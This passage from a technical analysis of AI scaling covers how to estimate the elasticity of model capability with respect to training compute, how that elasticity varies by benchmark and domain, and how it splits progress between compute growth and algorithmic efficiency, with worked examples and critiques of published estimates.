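These problems are hard to fix from outside the labs because, as Epoch AI notes, there is little public data on post-training compute. Published figures for a model also usually leave out the compute used to train any larger model it learned from. Simple comparisons between models can be misleading. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, and performed about as well. A line through those two models would have a slope near zero, but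 their recipes differed in too many ways for that slope to show what either company would gain from more compute.

Khatri and colleagues measured RL compute in GPU-hours, while Shen and colleagues used FLOP. The same chip can perform very different numbers of operations per hour in RL and pre-training, so GPU-hours from the two phases can't be added directly.

Inference compute, the compute used to run a model, can bias the slope even if the training compute figures are exact. Suppose capability rises by 0.45 percent for each 1 percent increase in training compute, and by 0.20 percent for each 1 percent increase in the number of tokens the model writes while working on a task. If every model writes the same number of tokens, the measured elasticity is 0.45. If a model with ten times the training compute also writes four times as many tokens, the measured elasticity is 0.45 + 0.20 × ln 4/ln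 10 ≈ 0.57.

However, a larger model uses more inference compute to produce the same number of tokens. With an even split between parameters and data, ten times the training compute makes the model about 3.2 times larger, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much compute to produce. Holding inference compute constant would cut the number of tokens by the same factor and lower the elasticity from 0.45 to 0.35. The 0.45 figure is better for measuring how much a model improves with training, while 0.35 is more relevant to someone with a fixed budget for running it.

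The return to RL can also look large or negligible for the same models, depending on how many attempts the test allows. In the chess experiments, RL steadily raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt but, except in the smallest model, barely changed the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts. More pre-training often raised the second share more than RL did.

### Causes, directions and checks

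| Cause | Effect on the elasticity | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A method whose savings grow with compute | Raises the true value; the old recipe's slope is too low | Fit each recipe separately and see whether the efficiency gain between them grows with compute |
| A poor rule for splitting compute between parameters and tokens | Lowers the true value as runs move away from the best split | Compare tokens per parameter with the best ratio at each scale |
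| Over-training at a constant ratio | Leaves the loss exponent almost unchanged | Plot reducible loss for several ratios on log-log axes and check that the lines are parallel |
| More over-training in small models than in large ones | Makes the measured slope too steep | Calculate tokens per parameter for every model, then convert to optimal compute |
| Too little new text | Lowers the true value towards zero, or below zero with too little weight decay | Count how often the model read its data, and refit the floor |
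| RL close to its ceiling | Lowers the return to RL towards zero | Continue the run and compare the S-shaped curve with the straight line |
| Uncounted RL compute that grows faster than pre-training compute | Makes the measured slope too steep | Repeat the estimate on models before RL, or with a range of assumed RL budgets |
| Uncounted RL compute concentrated in small models | Makes the measured slope too flat | Compare the gain from RL at each model size |
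| More inference compute for larger models | Makes the measured slope too steep | Fix the tokens and attempts per task, then repeat with a fixed inference budget |

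## Estimate the elasticity separately for each domain

More compute improves some skills faster than others, even when the recipe and the scale stay fixed. Some of this difference is real, and the rest comes from the tests, which vary in difficulty, scoring and how close models already are to full marks. These differences between tests can reverse the ranking of two domains.

### Exponents for twelve benchmarks

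Under the direct accuracy law, −ln Q = A·C^(−α), the elasticity is α·(−ln Q), so it depends on both the score Q and the exponent α. Krajewski and colleagues list the fitted constants for each of their twelve benchmarks in an appendix, but the column headings appear to be wrong. As labeled, HellaSwag would have an exponent of 13.4. The numbers make sense if the column headed "A" holds e^(−α) and the one headed "alpha" holds ln A.

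For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the two numbers are 0.6889 and 18.63. The exponent is therefore −ln(0.6889) ≈ 0.373. At 10^22 FLOP, the law gives a score of 46 percent and an elasticity of 0.373 × 0.78 ≈ 0.29. The same steps for the other benchmarks, with scores corrected for guessing, give:

| Benchmark | Subject | Exponent α | Score at 10^22 FLOP | Elasticity at 10^22 FLOP | Elasticity at a score of 50% |
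|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.373 | 46% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 0.287 | 73% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| SciQ | Science | 0.266 | 91% | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 0.226 | 43% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| TriviaQA | Factual knowledge | 0.207 | 39% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| ARC Challenge | Difficult school science | 0.186 | 35% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
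| ARC-Easy | Simpler school science | 0.184 | 64% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 0.182 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.175 | 34% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.154 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| LBPP | Harder programming | 0.138 | 9% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| WebQS | Factual knowledge | 0.129 | 21% | 0.20 | 0.09 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the highest elasticity is 13 times the lowest. LBPP has the highest because models solve only 9 percent of its problems, and SciQ has the lowest because they already answer 91 percent of its questions. When elasticities are compared at the same score, the ratio of any two is the ratio of their exponents, and the highest is only 2.9 times the lowest. LBPP then drops from first to eleventh, and SciQ rises from last to third.

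Grouping the benchmarks by subject explains little of the remaining spread. The exponents of the two factual knowledge tests differ by a factor of 1.6, while the averages for knowledge (0.168) and programming (0.157) are almost the same. Mathematics stands out, with an exponent more than twice that of either programming test. But it has only one benchmark, and a tenth of the training text came from a collection of worked mathematics solutions.

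The lowest exponent may partly reflect a ceiling on the score. When Krajewski and colleagues allowed a maximum below 100 percent, the fit for WebQS estimated a maximum of 51 percent. They consider that figure unlikely to be right, but using it cut the error in predicting larger runs from 7.3 to 1.3 percent of the score. Over a short range of compute, a slow rise towards 100 percent looks much like a faster rise towards a lower limit, and the same ambiguity arises between a loss floor and its exponent. The appendix gives no error bars, so differences of a few hundredths between exponents are weak evidence of a real difference.

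### Different skills, different best model sizes

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowledge and code need the same split of compute between parameters and tokens. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. About 58 percent of the training text was rich in facts and 20 percent contained code. At each budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss on correct answers, separately for knowledge questions and for code. They formed their hypotheses on nine datasets and confirmed them on ten others.

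Models did best on knowledge questions with more parameters than the usual optimum for general text, and best on code with fewer parameters and more tokens. The training mixture explained part of this difference. In further runs at the smallest compute budget, raising the share of knowledge or code data increased the best model size for that skill, but at equal shares the best size was still larger for knowledge. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts take more parameters to store because they are harder to compress than code.

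They did not estimate compute elasticities, but their result affects what such an elasticity means. A developer who picks one size for a general model leaves at least one skill away from its own optimum, where extra parameters and extra tokens no longer help equally. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a law with separate terms, −ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, from which one can calculate both effects. For a model trained with 10^22 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, the results are:

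| Benchmark | Skill | Rise in score from 1% more parameters | Rise in score from 1% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Knowledge | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| WebQS | Knowledge | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| HumanEval | Code | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| LBPP | Code | 0.18% | 0.37% |

WebQS therefore has a compute elasticity of 0.25 if all the extra compute goes into parameters, 0.15 if it all goes into tokens, and 0.20 if developers split it evenly. WebQS and LBPP follow the pattern Roberts and colleagues found, but HumanEval does not. The two projects used different data mixtures, and one measured loss while the other measured accuracy, so code itself may not be the cause of the disagreement. The HumanEval result is still a reason not to assume that every programming test depends mainly on data.

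Choosing one model size as a compromise between skills probably wastes little compute. Roberts and colleagues found that the best model size differed between validation texts by more than 30 percent at the smallest compute budget and by more than 10 percent at each of the three largest. If both exponents in the loss law are 1/3, a model 30 percent too large for its budget reaches the same loss as an optimally sized model trained with about 2 percent less compute. Such differences in the best model size can't explain a twofold gap in elasticity between domains.

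### Which scores keep a stable relation to compute

A relation between compute and score is useful for forecasting only if it holds for later models. Zhang and colleagues fitted the best attainable score at each level of compute on six benchmarks, and the relation held for later models on four: BBH (difficult reasoning), GPQA (science), MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories). On each of these, the share of newer models below the curve fitted to older ones stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Too many newer models scored above the curve on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set, and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

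Post-training explains much of this contrast. Models straight from pre-training scored close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so better post-training had more room to raise scores on those two without more pre-training compute.

Mathematics also shows how much the choice of scale matters. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 percent on MATH Level 5 over the period of their data, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. By the end, each unit of log model size added 0.76 to the log-odds on MATH Level 5 and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Multiplying by the share of questions still to be gained gives the elasticity of the score to model size:

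- MATH Level 5: 0.76 × 0.06 ≈ 0.05
- MMLU-Pro: 0.47 × 0.48 ≈ 0.23

A larger model therefore helps more with mathematics when the gain is measured in log-odds, but only about a fifth as much when it is measured as a proportion of the score. Similarly, GSM8K has the highest exponent in Apple's controlled runs, but Zhang and colleagues found that extra compute eventually raised GSM8K scores little or not at all on an older public leaderboard. They suspect that the test was too old or that its questions had leaked into training data.

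In an earlier comparison across developers, accuracy also rose faster with compute in mathematics, but most of the gap comes from the format of the questions. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP raised accuracy by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a vetted subset of GPQA, and by about 17 points on MATH Level 5. GPQA has four options per question, and correcting for guessing raises its 12 points to 12/0.75 = 16.

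Neither slope isolates the effect of compute. Denain notes that newer models outscored older ones with the same compute, and that the trends leave out many of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' later data on frontier models, GPQA Diamond scores still rose with compute but MATH Level 5 scores did not, probably because so many models were already near full marks on MATH Level 5.

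### Why domains differ

Zhang and colleagues extracted three common factors from their six benchmarks. One rose clearly with compute, and the other two were almost flat. This suggests that compute mainly raises a general ability, and that a model's particular strengths come mostly from its data and post-training. Six benchmarks are too few to establish that, but it fits the other evidence on causes.

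Measured elasticities differ between domains partly because each domain's share of the training data differs. Roberts and colleagues found that raising the share of code lowered the loss on code by more than moving up to the next compute budget did. A constant share mostly affects the level of a skill rather than its exponent, but a share that grows with compute makes the measured slope too steep. For example, ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and data, allows about 3.2 times as many tokens. If the share of code doubles at the same time, the model trains on 6.3 times as much code. Assuming that only code data improves performance on code, the data-dependent part of the error then falls as if its exponent were 1.6 times as large.

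The data share can't be the only cause. Krajewski and colleagues' mixture contained 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics, yet the programming tests had much lower exponents than GSM8K. The spread of difficulty within each test may explain some of this difference. A wide spread lowers a test's elasticity even when scores are equal, as the earlier item-response example showed.

Even within one benchmark, subjects can behave differently. Krajewski and colleagues checked how well each subject in MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, predicted the overall score. Sociology scores explained 99 percent of the variation, abstract algebra scores 52 percent, and college chemistry scores 40 percent. Some of the weaker results may be noise, since each subject has far fewer questions than the whole test.

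Agentic work adds the requirement that many steps succeed. Suppose a task has n independent steps, each with a success probability of e^(−A·C^(−α)), and any failure ruins the task. As with the earlier ten-token answers, overall success is the step probability to the power n, so

−ln(task success) = n·A·C^(−α).

The number of steps multiplies the constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. With α = 0.2, an agent that completes 35 percent of ten-step tasks has an elasticity of 0.2 × 1.05 ≈ 0.21. The elasticity would be the same for any number of steps, given the same α and success rate.

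The extra steps raise the compute at which a task becomes feasible. With α = 0.2, reaching a given success rate on ten steps takes 10^(1/0.2) = 100,000 times the compute needed for one step. Real agents may need much less, because they can often correct a mistake before it ruins the task.

Targeted post-training has probably widened the gaps between domains since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on a combined mathematics index. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. These measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier.

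Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, whose unusual machine-learning tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of setting. However, the analysis had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it could have missed a change. These growth rates over time don't measure compute elasticities, but they imply that a slope fitted across models from different dates will include more improvement in training recipes for mathematics and code than for less targeted domains.

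### What domain indices can show

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software engineering, based on subsets of the same benchmarks. Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, give these scores:

| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 166 | 170 | 164 |
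| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two domains are six points apart. At the earlier slopes of 4.0 to 6.5 ECI points per unit of ln C, raising the general index by that much would take about 2.5 to 4.5 times the compute. Relative strengths also vary by developer. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Anthropic's models have done better in software than expected from their general index. Their shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to a point or less by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

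These indices can't show which domain gains more from compute overall. Epoch AI puts each of them on the scale of the general index, so a model scores 170 in mathematics if its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general index of 170. If every model improved twice as fast in mathematics as in software, this rescaling would hide the difference. The indices can still show whether one family's larger models gain more in mathematics than is typical, if every model in the family has at least two benchmark results in the domain.

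A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee good results on other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The test didn't measure how performance changes with compute, but its result is a reason to check an elasticity estimated on a general index like the ECI before applying it to office work.

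### How a composite elasticity moves

When a composite score averages several benchmarks, its elasticity is a weighted average of theirs. For the simple average of two scores S₁ and S₂ with elasticities ε₁ and ε₂, it is

ε = (S₁·ε₁ + S₂·ε₂)/(S₁ + S₂).

The weights are the scores themselves, so they change as models improve. Take GSM8K for mathematics and TriviaQA for knowledge, using the fitted constants from the Apple runs. The figures for 10^24 FLOP extrapolate to about 27 times the compute of the largest run. The last row replaces GSM8K with an invented, harder mathematics test that has the same exponent, on which the same model scores 20 percent:

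| Compute and tests | Mathematics score | Mathematics elasticity | Knowledge score | Knowledge elasticity | Composite elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, GSM8K and TriviaQA | 46% | 0.29 | 39% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 10^24 FLOP, GSM8K and TriviaQA | 87% | 0.05 | 70% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10^24 FLOP, harder test and TriviaQA | 20% | 0.60 | 70% | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The composite elasticity falls by three quarters between the first two rows as both tests approach saturation. Mathematics becomes the less responsive domain instead of the more responsive one, although its exponent is constant. Replacing GSM8K then triples the composite elasticity without any change to the model. An analyst who compared only the first and third rows would see a modest decline in the returns to compute and miss that the new test had partly offset a large decline on the original tests.

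A composite can follow a smooth trend even when its component benchmarks scale at different rates. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct law to the average of ten benchmarks and predicted the average scores of larger models to within about 2 percent. The exponents of the individual benchmarks range from 0.129 to 0.287, so the exponent of the average applies only to that set of tests.

An index such as the ECI avoids the sudden jump because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, but its slope can still drift. Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal, and those with scores near 0 or 100 percent carry little. Suppose ability rises by 5 index points per unit of ln C in mathematics and by 3 in knowledge. With equal weights, the composite semi-elasticity is 4. If the mathematics tests saturate and their weight falls to a fifth, the semi-elasticity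 drops to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, even though progress has not slowed in either domain.

The remedy is to estimate the elasticity separately for each domain and combine the estimates with fixed weights that suit the question. When a benchmark has to be replaced, running the old and new benchmarks on the same models shows how much of any change in the elasticity comes from the replacement.

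## Use the elasticity to separate compute growth from the residual

Once an analyst has an elasticity for a fixed set of tests, they need only the growth rates of capability and compute to divide progress between compute and better methods. The calculation is one line of algebra, but small errors in the elasticity cause large errors in the result.

### The growth identity

The calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

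Y = F(A·C).

F can be any smooth, increasing function. Because A and C enter only as a product, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises Y by as much as 1 percent more compute does. Differentiating ln Y with respect to time gives

g_Y = ε·(g_C + g_A),

where each g is a growth rate per year in natural logarithms. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, for example, g_C is ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50. Solving for the growth of A gives

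g_A = g_Y/ε − g_C.

The first term, g_Y/ε, is the growth in effective compute that would explain the observed growth in capability. Subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves the residual. Compute's share of progress is

g_C/(g_C + g_A) = ε·g_C/g_Y.

For a capability index, points per year replace g_Y and the semi-elasticity k replaces ε.

Economists call the equivalent quantity for a whole economy the Solow residual, which is the growth in output that more labour and capital can't explain. Both residuals contain everything the calculation leaves out. For AI, that includes better data, post-training, uncounted reinforcement learning compute and longer answers, as well as any errors in the elasticity and the two growth rates.

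### Why the unit of capability cancels

Suppose someone relabels capability by replacing Y with Z = h(Y), where h is smooth and increasing. By the chain rule,

dZ/dt = h′(Y)·dY/dt and dZ/d ln C = h′(Y)·dY/d ln C.

The factor h′(Y) is the rate at which Z changes with Y. It appears in both the growth rate and the slope, so it cancels when we divide the growth rate by the slope. Both scales therefore give the same growth in effective compute.

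The index of Ho and colleagues provides a check. At the frontier it rises by 0.55 points a year, and k, their average slope within three model families, is 0.168, so the ratio is 3.27. Converting the index to the time horizon with their link multiplies both numbers by 3.69, to 2.03 and 0.62, and leaves the ratio unchanged.

The growth rate and the slope must be measured on the same scale and at the same level of capability, because h′(Y) can vary. Suppose the log-odds of a benchmark score rise by 1.0 a year and by 0.34 per unit of ln C. Effective compute then grows by 1.0/0.34 ≈ 2.94 log units a year. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency grows 4.2-fold. At a score of 50 percent, the same rates are 25 percentage points a year and 8.5 points per unit of ln C, so the ratio is still 2.94. But at a score of 90 percent, the slope is only 3.1 points per unit of ln C. Dividing the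 25 points by this slope would give efficiency growth of nearly 800-fold a year.

### A worked example with three slopes

With an index growth of 0.55 points a year, compute growth of 4.5-fold and k = 0.168, the calculation goes as follows:

1. 0.55/0.168 ≈ 3.27, so effective compute grows e^3.27 ≈ 26-fold a year.
2. 3.27 − 1.50 = 1.77, so efficiency grows e^1.77 ≈ 5.9-fold a year. Dividing 26 by 4.5 gives about the same answer.
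3. Compute's share of progress is 1.50/3.27 ≈ 46 percent.

The lowest and highest of the three family slopes give very different results:

| Slope k | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 98-fold | 22-fold | 33% |
| 0.168 (mean) | 26-fold | 5.9-fold | 46% |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 16-fold | 3.5-fold | 55% |

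The highest slope is 1.7 times the lowest, but the efficiency gains differ by more than a factor of six because the calculation divides by k and then takes an exponential. The compute share is proportional to k, so it is the steadier number to report.

Sampling error in the mean slope alone makes the efficiency figure nearly useless. The spread of the three slopes gives a rough 95 percent interval of 0.06 to 0.27 for the mean. Across that interval, the yearly efficiency gain ranges from 1.7-fold to more than 1,000-fold, and the compute share ranges from about 16 to 74 percent.

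The other inputs matter less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, which would lower the central efficiency gain to 5.3-fold and raise the compute share to 49 percent. Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67 points a year for the index's growth. With k at 0.168, the low end implies an efficiency gain of 3.2-fold and a compute share of 56 percent, and the high end implies 12-fold and 38 percent.

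Compute's share also depends on the period. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 points a year before it and 0.689 after. If k and compute growth stayed the same, the yearly gain in efficiency rose from 1.8-fold to 13-fold, and compute's share fell from 72 to 37 percent. The break may not be real, since their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. If it is real, some of the later gain may have come from the extra inference compute that reasoning models use.

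### Comparing published estimates

Ho and colleagues calculated the residual from the intercept b, which reflects the quality of the recipe, for each frontier model that was not distilled. The intercept rose by 0.297 points a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) gives their central estimate of sixfold a year. The growth identity implies the same rise in b, since 0.55 − 0.168 × 1.50 ≈ 0.297. By model family, their estimates were fourfold with the LLaMA 2 slope, fivefold with LLaMA and 20-fold (interval 7-fold to 50-fold) with LLaMA 3.1. When they followed the best recipes at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

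In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker solved the same identity using their within-family elasticity of 0.454. They got a g_A of 1.265, or about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

The central estimates of sixfold and 3.5-fold look close, but they agree partly by accident. On the time-horizon scale, the index growth of Ho and colleagues implies a doubling about every four months, whereas Whitfill and colleagues start from a long-run trend of one doubling every seven months. Ho and colleagues also have the higher elasticity, which offsets their faster growth. Exchanging the inputs, with compute growing 4.5-fold in every case, removes the agreement:

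| Elasticity of the time horizon | Efficiency gain if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Efficiency gain if it doubles about every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.454 | 3.0-fold | 19-fold |
| 0.62 | 1.5-fold | 5.9-fold |

The top left figure is 3.0 instead of the published 3.5 because Whitfill and colleagues took both growth rates from their own sample of models.

Forecasters who combine several kinds of evidence reach similar central figures. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland estimates that efficiency grows 6.3-fold a year and compute 4.5-fold, so compute accounts for 45 percent of the progress. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author of the index paper, gives a best guess of tenfold annual efficiency growth, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Compute's share would then be about 40 percent, with a range of 28 to 68 percent.

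One can also use the identity to test an estimate of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines growth in hardware, investment and algorithms into a deliberately conservative estimate of tenfold growth in effective compute per year. With k = 0.168, the index would rise by 0.168 × 2.30 ≈ 0.39 points a year, which is below the interval that Ho and colleagues measured. Either efficiency has grown faster than that estimate or k is higher than 0.168.

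Falling prices are a poor proxy for the growth of A. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price of a fixed capability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the threshold. Those figures reflect cheaper hardware, changes in profit margins and smaller models that developers distil or over-train to make them cheap to run.

### Partial and total elasticity

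In the growth identity, methods and compute are separate causes of progress, but developers also use compute to run experiments that improve their methods. The elasticity ε holds methods fixed, so it is a partial elasticity. A total elasticity also includes the effect of the better methods that developers find by using additional compute.

Whitfill and colleagues derive the total elasticity from a standard economic model of research:

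g_A = c·X^λ/A^φ.

X is the compute used for experiments and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much more experimenting speeds up progress, and φ describes how much harder new improvements become to find as methods get better. If methods improve at a steady rate, the right side must stay constant, so λ·g_X = φ·g_A. The growth of A is then r·g_X, where r = λ/φ. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, substituting this into the growth identity gives

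total elasticity = ε·(1 + r).

With ε = 0.454 and r = 0.95, the total elasticity is 0.454 × 1.95 ≈ 0.89. Increasing both training and experiment compute tenfold eventually multiplies the time horizon by 7.7, compared with 2.8 when methods are fixed.

The earlier ratio of 0.79 between past growth in the time horizon and past growth in compute is an estimate of this total elasticity.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) is the source of the 0.95 value. Ho and Whitfill estimated that efficiency grew by 1.1 log units a year, OpenAI's compute spending by 1.3 and its staff by 0.85. They gave compute a weight of 0.67 because it accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Dividing efficiency growth by the weighted growth in inputs gives r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95.

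The elasticity of 0.89 therefore applies when staff and compute grow together. If compute grows without extra staff, only 0.67 of r applies, and the total elasticity is 0.454 × (1 + 0.67 × 0.95) ≈ 0.74. Whitfill and colleagues consider this case in an appendix, but they give the weight of 0.67 to labour, which would lower the elasticity to 0.60. They cite Ho and Whitfill for that weight, so they appear to have swapped the two weights.

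The value of r also depends on the residual. If efficiency grew 5.9-fold a year, as the index suggests, instead of threefold, r would be 1.77/1.15 ≈ 1.54. The total elasticity would then be 0.454 × (1 + 1.54) ≈ 1.15.

The difference between the two elasticities matters most when compute growth slows. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the growth rate of compute then halves to 2.1-fold a year:

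| What happens to methods | Fall in the growth rate of the time horizon | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| They improve as fast as before | 29% | 9.8 months |
| They slow partly, because staff keeps growing | About 45% | About 13 months |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 50% | 14 months |

The first row uses only the partial elasticity. The second uses the appendix estimate by Whitfill and colleagues, and swapping the two weights changes it only slightly.

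Their main forecast uses the last row's assumption and OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending. In that forecast, AI reaches a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer for an 80 percent success rate, at seven years, because models reach that rate later and more of the required growth falls in the slow period.

The model assumes that compute is what limits research, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems take over the research and improve methods rapidly without more compute. If that happened, a compute slowdown would delay progress less than the last row suggests.

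Which elasticity to use depends on which compute changes. A company deciding whether to enlarge one training run needs the partial elasticity, while a government considering a limit on all AI compute needs the total one. If the limit applied only to the size of training runs, the partial elasticity would again be closer to correct, because companies could continue their experiments.

### An experiment on professional work

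*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) applies a similar split to work done by people. Merali randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to complete tasks from their professions with one of 13 language models or without AI. Each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8 percent, and Merali attributes 56 percent of this reduction to compute and 44 percent to better methods.

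The calculation has three steps:

1. A regression of log task time on the model's release date gives a reduction of 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year.
2. A separate regression of log task time on log compute gives a reduction of 0.0608 for each tenfold increase. Compute grew about sixfold a year among the models, so its contribution is 0.0608 × log₁₀(6.2) ≈ 0.048 a year.
3. The difference, 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035, is the contribution of better methods.

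These figures actually give a split of 58 to 42 percent, which also appears in the paper's discussion.

The regression in the second step controls for the profession and the task but not for the model's release date. Models with more compute also tended to be newer, so the coefficient of 0.0608 includes some of the effect of better methods. Subtracting it from the total therefore overstates the contribution of compute and understates that of methods. Random assignment makes the users of different models comparable, but it doesn't separate a model's compute from the methods used to build it. Merali describes a regression that includes both release date and compute, which would address the problem, but its results are not in the paper's tables.

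The two regressions also cover different people. The compute regression includes 316 people who used AI, while the release-date regression includes at least 470, among them the group without AI, which Merali treats as having a model from November 2022. The yearly gain of 0.083 may therefore include some of the benefit of having any AI at all.

Even without these problems, the experiment would be too small to determine the split. The compute coefficient has a standard error of 0.0593, almost as large as the coefficient. Across the coefficient's 95 percent interval, compute's share of the gain ranges from about −50 to +170 percent.

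Merali also compared analysis and writing with agentic tasks, which require several steps and outside tools. Access to AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks but only $0.34 on the agentic ones. Participants could use the AI models only through a text chat with limited tools, so the result may underestimate what current agents can do.

The evidence that agentic work benefits less from better models is weaker. Task time fell by 10.7 percent a year for analytical tasks and 4.8 percent for agentic ones, and the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When Merali controlled for the participants' backgrounds and abilities, the reductions were about 10.5 and 9.6 percent, so the gap almost disappeared. The compute regressions also show no sign of a lower return on agentic tasks, but they are very imprecise.

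In the quality results, the elasticity depends on whether people are involved. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, each tenfold increase in compute raised their grades by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. When people used the models, the grades didn't rise with compute. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for assisted work is a gain of about 0.27 points, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. An elasticity measured on models alone can therefore overstate how much added compute improves the work of people who use them.

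### When methods change the slope

The growth identity gives a single split between compute growth and the residual only if better methods multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If a new method also makes the line relating capability to compute steeper, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM, the split depends on the compute scale at which one measures it.

Suppose an old recipe has a slope of 0.12 index points per unit of ln C and a new one has a slope of 0.168, and both give the same capability at 10^22 FLOP. A developer moves from the old recipe at 10^24 FLOP to the new one at 10^25, and the model gains 0.61 points. The developer could have made the two changes in either order:

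| Order of changes | Gain from compute | Gain from the recipe | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute first, then the new recipe | 0.28 | 0.33 | 45% |
| New recipe first, then more compute | 0.39 | 0.22 | 64% |

Both rows are correct. About 0.11 points of the gain occur only when the developer makes both changes, so no calculation can assign them to one cause alone. Averaging the two orders attributes 55 percent of the gain to compute, but averaging is a convention.

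The efficiency gain has the same ambiguity. The old recipe needs 6.3 times as much compute to match the new one at 10^24 FLOP, and 16 times as much at 10^25. Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention, as in the earlier comparison of transformers with LSTMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that the steady growth of compute may have produced much of the measured progress in algorithms in this way.

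Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their rate would depend on scale if k changed, but they did not have enough data to test whether it does. Until such data exist, anyone estimating the split should state the reference recipe and the amount of compute, and report the split in both orders if the slopes differ.

### When one regression supplies both numbers

Many studies skip the within-family step and instead regress capability on compute and release date together. They interpret the coefficient on the date as progress in methods. The correlation between compute and date can badly distort the result, as an example shows.

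In the extreme case, every model would lie exactly on the compute trend, with ln C rising by 1.5 a year. Let m be the yearly gain that the regression attributes to the date. Any k and m that satisfy 1.5k + m = 0.55 then fit the index equally well:

| Slope k | Yearly gain m from better methods | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 55-fold |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.4-fold |

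Real models don't all lie on the trend, so we can use a regression to choose between these rows. But the regression depends on models with unusually large or small compute for their date, and their developers may also have had unusually good or bad methods.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) makes this criticism of a well-known estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The latter paper analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. A halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. The paper's equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, so it treats all laboratories in the same year as equally efficient.

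Whitfill simplifies the problem by considering only the number of training tokens, D. If laboratories differ in efficiency, the regression's estimate of the data exponent β approaches

β·(1 + S/V).

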